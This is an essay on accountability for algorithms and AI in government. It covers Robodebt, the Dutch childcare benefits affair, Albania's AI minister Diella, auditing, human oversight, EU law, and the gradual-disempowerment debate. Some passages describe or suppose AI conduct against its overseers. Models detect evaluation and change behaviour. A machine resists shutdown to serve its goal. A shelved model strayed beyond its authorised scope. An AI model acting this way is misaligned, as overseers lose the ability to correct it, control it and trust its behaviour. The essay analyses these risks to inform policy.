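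Good institutions can make up for much of this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) applies Bovens's conditions to several kinds of AI, including the statistical tools, such as COMPAS, that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The makers' trade secrets keep defendants from seeing how these tools work, and neither the makers nor the courts have to justify errors before any regular forum. Rost says the tools are simple enough to audit, but no one has to audit them.

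Medical devices that use AI are at least as complicated as the sentencing tools, and the American regulator had authorised more than 1,250 of them by early 2025. The regulator reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm in a database and can order a recall. Rost rates accountability as "strong" for the devices and "strained" for the sentencing tools. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest accountability depends at least as much on the rules around a system as on the system itself.

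### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines create a problem no regulator can fix. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so the maker answers for its faults, and an operator who misuses it answers for the misuse.
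3. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
4. It would therefore be unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Society must then give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Step 3 doesn't apply to every machine in government. The Norwegian software only follows fixed rules, so its makers can predict every result. Many predictive models stop learning before an agency starts to use them. Nobody can foresee each of their mistakes, but testers can estimate how many to expect.

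The usual reply to Matthias is that designers, buyers and ministers remain responsible for their own choices. The designer chose what the model predicts, the buyer chose how thoroughly to test it, and the minister decided whether people could appeal. They also knew that the model was unpredictable. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open is still responsible if it bites someone, even though he couldn't foresee whom it would bite.

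The reply is weaker when everybody has been careful. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 500 of every 10,000 applicants, and a ministry replaces them with a well-tested model that wrongly refuses 200. The ministry was right to switch, so it is hard to say whom a family among the 200 should blame. An essay from the Uehiro Oxford Institute argues that a justified decision to risk a bad outcome may not be enough to make someone genuinely morally responsible for it.

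But the family may not need anyone to blame. The ministry can still owe them an explanation, a corrected decision and compensation, much as the law often makes employers pay for accidents that weren't their fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split the responsibility gap into four gaps, including one for blame and one for public accountability. A government can close the accountability gap by law, even if philosophers never agree about blame.

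Dividing the responsibility is a more practical difficulty. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog says it is hard to make a clear case against either the institution that uses a system or the programmers who built it. For example, a supplier might say the county's data were bad, the county that it trusted the supplier, and the caseworker that she followed the score, and all three may be telling the truth.

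A government could name in advance the office that answers for each system, but this works only if that office can also stop the system. Otherwise its staff may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who take the blame for a machine they barely control.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates many benefits from what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office records income over a whole year or period of employment. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the government compared the two records to find people it had overpaid. If people couldn't explain a difference, which often required payslips that were years old, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as what they had earned in each one.

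Leah, an invented claimant, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. She earns nothing while claiming, so she correctly receives A$550 each fortnight.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. With that income she could have claimed only

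$$550 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 125$$

dollars a fortnight. The system concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,525 from her. She owes nothing. The calculation has no arithmetical mistake, but Leah never earned A$1,000 in any fortnight. Averaging is reliable for people with steady incomes, and people who move on and off benefits seldom have one.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after conceding a Federal Court case brought by a claimant, Deanna Amato. It later refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

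Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission into Robodebt. Its 2023 report calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debts gave evidence. The commission also found that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

The algorithm's part in this was small. It compared two numbers, divided one of them by 26 and sent out letters. Staff had used averages before, mostly as a last resort, and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake about Leah. Automation removed the person who might have phoned her employer, and it made the mistake easy to repeat. Officials had looked into about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the automated system was soon sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

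People were responsible for the rest of what went wrong. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet left this out, and the commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding. When tribunal members later ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt, the department accepted the result for the individual claimant and did not appeal, which kept the question out of the courts that could have settled it for everyone. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

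Australia therefore had bodies that could ask questions, but the people they questioned gave false or incomplete answers. The consequences have also been limited. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but it could not fine or demote those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, then reversed that decision in 2025.

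### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a learning algorithm helped officials choose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance for childcare in advance and checks afterwards whether they qualified. For years, officials read the law to mean that parents who made even a small mistake had to repay the whole year's allowance. A family that received €9,000 but paid only €800 of its €1,000 share of the costs could owe the full €9,000, rather than an amount proportional to the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019.

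From 2013 the tax administration also used a model that gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials checked the applications with the highest scores without being given any explanation of the score. For part of that time, the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

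But the affair didn't start with the model. Fraud teams had been investigating childcare agencies and sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's clients because they assumed that 80% were cheating. In 2014 they cut off about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Officials then left important documents out of the files they gave to the courts. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and found that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

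A more accurate model would have helped some of the innocent people whom the scores picked out, but it would still have sent families who had made small mistakes to officials who demanded everything back. A more lenient repayment rule would have spared most families from ruin, but the model would still have singled out foreigners.

The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, most of whom can claim at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte's party won, and he stayed on as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

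Supporters of government by AI can reasonably cite both affairs. In both countries, officials concealed problems, and the forums that should have stopped them took years to do so. A machine told to recover only what each person owed would have followed that instruction every time. But its instructions would have come from the same people who wanted the averages and the full repayments. Handing the decisions to a machine would have left those people in place and removed some of the staff who objected.

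### Diella and the agency that built it

In September 2025, Albania planned to have Diella, its AI minister, choose the winners of all public tenders, according to anticor.world (2025). Tirana Times (2025) quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

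Albanian law doesn't seem to make clear who is responsible for Diella's decisions. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so the appointment looks symbolic. Tirana Times reported that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. But a year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported that the government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Both reports can be true if Rama answers to parliament for the project as a whole, but a company that loses a tender still doesn't know whom to sue. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

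Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an account of the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them by August 2026.

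Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) puts the value of the 19 AKSHI tenders under investigation at about €59 million. The contract to develop Diella is not among them, and ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to commit fraud.

In a statement reported by Tirana Times, prosecutors also alleged that the suspects used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. OCCRP reported that prosecutors suspect them of kidnapping one entrepreneur and threatening to kill him. Losing bidders use appeals to make an agency explain its decision. If they are too frightened to appeal, nobody will point out when software picks the wrong winner, even if it usually picks the right one.

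In November 2026 the government presented a new procurement model, in which a central body will buy on behalf of ministries. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, says decision-making "will remain human". Diella will supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. It will also collect companies' paperwork from more than 40 public registers. Rama said his government was ready to start building the system, which Diella was supposed to run when he appointed it minister 14 months earlier.

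A second AI system, Gjoni, will focus on particular procurement processes. According to Albeu, Rama expects that losing bidders will at first use the promised manual checks to go through every page of the process.

On paper, this moves Diella from having the final say to a role closer to advising, and an official can again answer for each contract. How much this matters depends on whether the official can reject Diella's evaluation and on what happens when a losing bidder finds a mistake. Reading the pages informs the bidder, but it provides accountability only if somebody has to respond to the complaint and can overturn the award. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that a specific, named person should be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

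Rama's speech also contained an argument for ordinary reform. He said that contracts negotiated directly, without a prior public notice, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. These are the government's figures, and they don't show how honestly the remaining tenders were run. But if they are right, most of the drop came before Diella existed.

### Whether software is easier to audit than an official

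Nobody can directly observe why an official refused an application. She may not know herself, and she has every reason to give a respectable explanation. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. They distinguish the program that scores people from the process that produced it, in which people chose what the program should predict, which facts it could use and which past cases it learned from. Investigators can examine each of these choices.

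Auditors can also rerun old cases with one detail changed. An auditor could take 10,000 Dutch childcare applications, change only the applicant's nationality and run the model again. If it flagged 900 of them with a foreign nationality and 600 with a Dutch one, nationality would account for the extra 300. The fraud teams who assumed that 80% of parents were cheating could not have been tested this way, because they would have remembered the families from the first time.

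This test would miss a model that didn't use nationality but penalised neighbourhoods where many foreigners live. To catch such a model, auditors would have to compare how it treats different groups with how those groups behave. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar with the hospital software, and found that its designers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. No one could have traced the same mistake so precisely through the separate judgements of thousands of doctors.

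Kleinberg and colleagues make their claim conditional on regulation. The agency has to keep the training data, the program and a record of the design choices, including old versions, because a tenant may complain about a decision that last year's software made. Someone independent needs the right to examine all of this, even when the supplier calls it a trade secret. Without these rules, defendants can't inspect COMPAS, even though the software is fairly simple.

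The argument also works best for models that give a fixed score. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so auditors need many runs to learn how it usually behaves. Rost adds that recent advanced models can detect when somebody is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to their inner workings doesn't solve the problem. Auditing human officials poses a similar difficulty, because they also behave better during an inspection.

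Robodebt shows that being able to audit an algorithm isn't enough without people willing to act on its flaws. Its income averaging was unusually transparent for a government algorithm. Anyone who knew the rule could see what was wrong with it, and several people said so early on.

### Whether human overseers catch the mistakes

Governments often promise that a person will check the machine's decisions. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such checks. He compared them with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and have trouble judging which is which.

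Green thinks such policies can do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that its overseers can correct it. The agency would then need approval from a body that answers to the public.

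Some overseers do better than Green's conclusion suggests. Allegheny County's child welfare hotline uses software to score families for risk, and a technical fault once showed staff the wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had taken the calls and could look at the family's records, so they had some basis for disagreeing.

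The Dutch officials who checked high-risk applications had much less information, since they saw that the score was high but not why. Reviewers also need time. Someone who reviews 160 cases in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, which is enough to confirm a score but hardly enough to investigate it. An agency that cuts staff because the machine is faster will tend to leave its overseers with a workload like this.

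A human check also helps only when the human applies a better standard than the machine. An official who reviewed Leah's debt carefully but accepted averages as proof of it would have confirmed the full amount.

### What EU law requires

European law relies on both human review and records that outsiders can check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, people can also demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision. Norway, which follows the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used the exception for decisions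 authorised by law when it legislated for the Housing Bank.

The word "alone" seemed to leave a large loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

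By the same reasoning, a public agency might not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The ruling doesn't specify how often an official has to disagree with the software before the decision counts as her own.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. When a company claims that its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

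The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document how the system works, and design it to log its activity and allow human oversight. Authorities will have to appoint overseers with the necessary training and power, and assess the likely effects on people's rights before first using the system. Anyone harmed by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played in it.

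These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

The Act addresses part of Green's criticism. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and stop the system. But the Act doesn't require an agency to prove by experiment that its overseers catch mistakes. It also lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities, so in some countries a company that breaks the rules may face fines that a ministry would not.

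Robodebt would probably not have counted as AI under the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 makes no such exception, so in Europe the claimants would have had to rely on the older law.

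## Whether decisions that have been handed over can be taken back

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that a legislature may not hand its power to anybody else, because the people lend it that power only "to make laws, and not to make legislators". Similarly, someone who asks a friend to sell her house hasn't allowed the friend to pick a stranger to sell it. By Locke's reasoning, a parliament may let software calculate housing allowances under a rule that parliament wrote, but it may not let a machine write the rule. Even a unanimous vote in parliament couldn't authorize that, because the power belongs to the voters.

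Modern law is more permissive. American courts usually require only that Congress give an "intelligible principle" to guide the use of the power it delegates, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since the 1930s. Caputo notes that on questions of great importance, Congress must also be extremely explicit that it is delegating. Germany's constitution requires any law that lets ministers issue regulations to state the content, purpose and extent of the power.

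In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws alone. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then Hitler had banned every party but his own. Parliament renewed it twice, and in 1943 Hitler extended it himself. Parliament could legally have let the act lapse in 1937, but nobody was left in it who would vote against renewal. The same difference between having the legal power to take decisions back and being able to use it matters when the decisions are handed to machines. Sætra's defence of machine government relies on control and a backup, and both have to work years after the handover.

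### Switching the machine off

Rost explains that democracies can delegate to central banks and regulators because the legislature can monitor them, judge their performance and withdraw the power. He would ask the same of an AI with authority. Identifiable human institutions must have the power to overrule it and be capable of using that power. A parliament would not meet this requirement if it needed the AI's help to work out whether the AI was failing.

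Simple decisions are easy to take back. Most Dutch voters used voting machines until activists showed in 2006 that they could tamper with the machines. By 2008 the government had gone back to paper and pencil, which was easy because everybody still knew how to mark a ballot. Norway could probably take back decisions about its housing allowance too. If a person needed ten minutes for each of the 1.5 million decisions a year, the work would take 250,000 hours, or about 150 full-time staff.

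Decisions that need judgement are harder to take back. Suppose a county has 40 housing officers who each handle 50 cases a month. It hands their work to a machine and keeps only five officers. Ten years later the council votes to switch the machine off. The five officers can handle 250 of the 2,000 cases that arrive each month. If the county trains five more officers every month, it needs seven months to get back to 40, and by then 7,000 tenants are waiting. The council can vote to end the arrangement in an afternoon, but members who foresee that queue will probably leave the machine on.

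### How people lose the ability to take over

Training takes even longer if the remaining officers are out of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, but three months is a very short time for a drop of that size.

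Some skills last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a simulator with the automation turned off. They could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. Housing officers might remember how to process a claim but not how to tell which tenant is in real trouble.

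Agencies also rebuild their records around the AI system. Housing officers, for example, once made notes about each tenant's situation. If the new forms collect only the data the model uses, an officer who takes over a case could find no account of what happened to the tenant. Regulations may also refer to the system's score, and other agencies may design their software to receive it. Switching the system off would then mean changing those regulations and that software too.

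Each handover can look harmless by itself. Suppose a county has ten offices and needs to borrow caseworkers from three of them to cover for a failed machine. After seven handovers, three offices still have caseworkers, so the county can still cover for a failed machine. The eighth handover leaves two, and the county can no longer cover for any of its eight machines. A review of the eighth proposal alone would show the usual saving and a system as reliable as the other seven. Sætra calls this slow spread "AI creep" and warns that it could produce rule by AI that nobody designed or voted for.

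Competition between countries makes it hard to take decisions back from AI. If a country that keeps people in charge grows by 2% a year and its rival grows by 3%, after 20 years the first country's economy will be about 18% smaller than if it had grown at its rival's rate. Its generals and finance minister will both ask why it still keeps human checks. Nobody has measured how much such checks slow growth, and careful countries might grow faster if they avoid expensive mistakes. But a government that merely fears falling behind has the same reason to drop the checks.

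### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turn these pressures into an argument about whole societies. They don't assume that any machine seizes power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems serving them partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
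3. As AI does more of the work and thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, for example, and win laws that make workers even less necessary.
6. Together, these changes could leave people permanently unable to influence what happens to them.

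A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey. If machines produced the revenue and did the policing, the ruler would lose both reasons to treat citizens well. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their governments need taxpayers less and often give citizens little say. But oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

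A right to take decisions back from AI might stop working even if it stays in the constitution. Voters are hard to ignore partly because they also do the work, and they would lose that leverage if AI did it instead. A government that ignored an election today would face the kind of refusal by officials that Livermore values, and other people would strike or stop paying taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect societies to invest less in human skills as machines take over work, which would make it harder to hand that work back to people. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its operator told it to.

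### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power to AI. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their owners, who are people. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned. He thinks the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would keep their power unless the AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its makers and users didn't intend. He sees the likely danger as a small group of people ending up with nearly all the power, and guesses that this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to well-aligned AI.

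Whether an AI system or its owner keeps control matters a great deal for the future of humanity, but less for whether citizens can take a decision back. A tenant in Pennsylvania who wants her county to resume making decisions about rent aid is equally stuck in either case.

Kulveit replies that Davidson's answer depends on whom a government's AI obeys. If it serves the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge may just approve what it produces. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how much they collect or what they spend it on. If the AI obeys one leader personally, a republic has become a dictatorship. The British monarchy is an example of formal power becoming empty, but this did not happen quietly, since the English fought a civil war against one king and drove out another before Parliament became supreme.

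Davidson also thinks people could deal with the problems as they appear. A coup may succeed before anybody can respond, but a slow loss of power gives people years to notice, and they would have AI to help them. Only a few states and companies would need to agree on limits. Kulveit and his co-authors are less confident. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of them says the crucial question is whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Towns in an arms race might use AI diplomats to negotiate peace, or the diplomats might compete to make threats that their own side couldn't withdraw. Leaders could also see the danger and accept a later loss of control in exchange for wealth and power now.

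Waiting is also a problem because people can correct a slow loss of power only while they still have the ability to do so, and they are losing that ability. Rost finds that when a machine is far more capable than people, checks that normally work separately start to fail together, because they all depend on people's capacity to oversee the machine. For example, a court can't easily catch what the legislature missed if neither understands the machine.

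Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss of power worse but none, such as resistance, that slows it down. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Expectations can matter as much as the technology. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of rule by AI might similarly cause a political revolt long before any machine rules.

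Historical evidence supports Jedlička, but many of the ways people resisted in the past worked because somebody needed those people. A dockers' strike can close a port only if the port can't unload ships without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will work best early on, when AI has given people the least reason to resist.

Losing power might not be bad, either. Davidson calls people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, suggested when the paper came out in January 2025 that a peaceful decline in human power might be good from an impartial point of view, as most people think the decline of the aristocracy was. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who could use it to improve their own lives. It is an open question whether AI systems can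 benefit in that way. Davidson's point is more useful to supporters of government by AI, although it supports delegation more clearly than permanent delegation. A country could let an AI that seems excellent make decisions and still keep a way to take back control, in case the AI turns out to be worse than it seemed.

### Systems that nobody can switch off now

Supporters of government by AI can reply that people live with this kind of dependence now. No modern city could manage for long without its electricity grid, and no government could abolish its central bank next week without a financial crisis. Yet few people feel they have lost the right to govern themselves because they depend on the grid.

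A country can depend on a service without depending on whoever runs it, though. New Zealand needed a central bank throughout, but its parliament told the bank in 2018 to consider employment as well as inflation, and five years later a new government told it to go back to inflation alone. A machine that allocated hospital places would be no worse than a central bank in this respect if parliament could change the machine's objective function, or replace it with another company's system, while patients continued to get treatment. It would be worse if only the supplier understood the function, or if nobody could predict what a change would do.

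Human rulers also sometimes refuse to leave. A machine has no family to enrich and need not fear prison after losing office, so in these respects it might be easier to remove than a dictator. But a machine could last indefinitely, while dictators grow old, and it could do much of the work that dictators must leave to generals and tax collectors, who may turn against them.

A machine may also have a reason to resist even if power isn't one of its goals. If its goal is to keep homelessness low, and it predicts that homelessness would rise without it, preventing a shutdown would serve that goal. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, despite having reasons to resist. Rost notes that nobody yet knows whether engineers can make a system corrigible if it is capable of resisting. Even if the machine cooperates, the company that sells it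 and the officials whose budgets depend on it may resist.

### What AI developers say about irrevocable power

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct and shut down AI. The company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but it considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody can revoke a much bigger step and wants to avoid it for now. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the company also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

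OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, commits OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A machine ruler that followed its own judgement about the common good, like the one Lechterman imagines, would break that rule.

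Stating a principle is easier than building a model that follows it. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The principles also put the developer near the top of the chain of command, so a government that ran its services on such a model would share the power to shut it down with a private company. The company could withdraw or retrain the model for its own reasons. It could also rewrite the principles, which no voter approved.

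### Safeguards and what they cost

A government that wants to be able to return decisions to people can pay to keep that ability and test whether it works. The county with 24,000 housing cases a year could have two full-time officers decide a random 5% of them, or 1,200, without seeing the machine's answer. If the officers usually disagree with the machine in 10% of cases, the county should expect about 120 disagreements a year, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than about 20. A rise to 180 would mean that the machine, the officers or the tenants had changed, and the county could find out which.

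In Colorado, for example, machines count the votes, but since 2017 officials have checked random samples of paper ballots by hand after statewide elections and compared them with the machines' results. If they find too many differences, they check more ballots, up to a full count. These checks depend on having a record that people can read without the machines.

The county has to decide whose answer counts in the sample. If the machine is right in 90% of cases and the officers in 80%, using the officers' answers would cause about 120 extra mistakes a year. If their answers never count, the officers may stop taking care, and the county learns less about whether they could do the job. It could limit the harm by using the officers' answers only where tenants can appeal quickly.

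To test the whole office, the county could turn the machine off for one week a year and have people handle every case, including those that usually go through without human review. It can measure how many cases they finish and how many they get wrong, and compare the results with the previous year's. Experience with manual work can matter in an emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the grid's control systems. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. Staff who had never worked without the computers might have taken much longer.

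If the machine's decisions are worth $10 million a year more than people's, a week without it costs about $190,000, and giving up its answers in 5% of cases costs $500,000. Together these costs are about 7% of the gain. The county also has to train and pay enough people for the rehearsal, although they can do other jobs for most of the year. Leaving wages aside, if being stuck with a faulty machine would cost $20 million, the safeguards are worth having when the chance of needing them is above about 3.5% a year.

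With an expiry date, the machine's authority would end after, say, four years unless the council reviewed the latest rehearsal and sample results and voted to renew it. Short terms cost more per year, because a supplier that spends $10 million on setting up a system needs to recover $2.5 million a year over four years, compared with $1 million a year over ten. Renewal can also become automatic, as the German parliament's votes showed. A council that could not run the service without the machine would have no real choice at the deadline, so the rehearsal needs to happen early enough to hire people before the vote if it fails.

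Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on the use of AI as costly "stopgaps", because competition will keep pushing people to remove them. Limits on AI in rent aid are fairly safe from that pressure, since a neighbouring county gains little by deciding its cases 7% more efficiently. But an army that fears a faster enemy might keep its rehearsals only if the enemy agrees to hold them too and lets inspectors watch.
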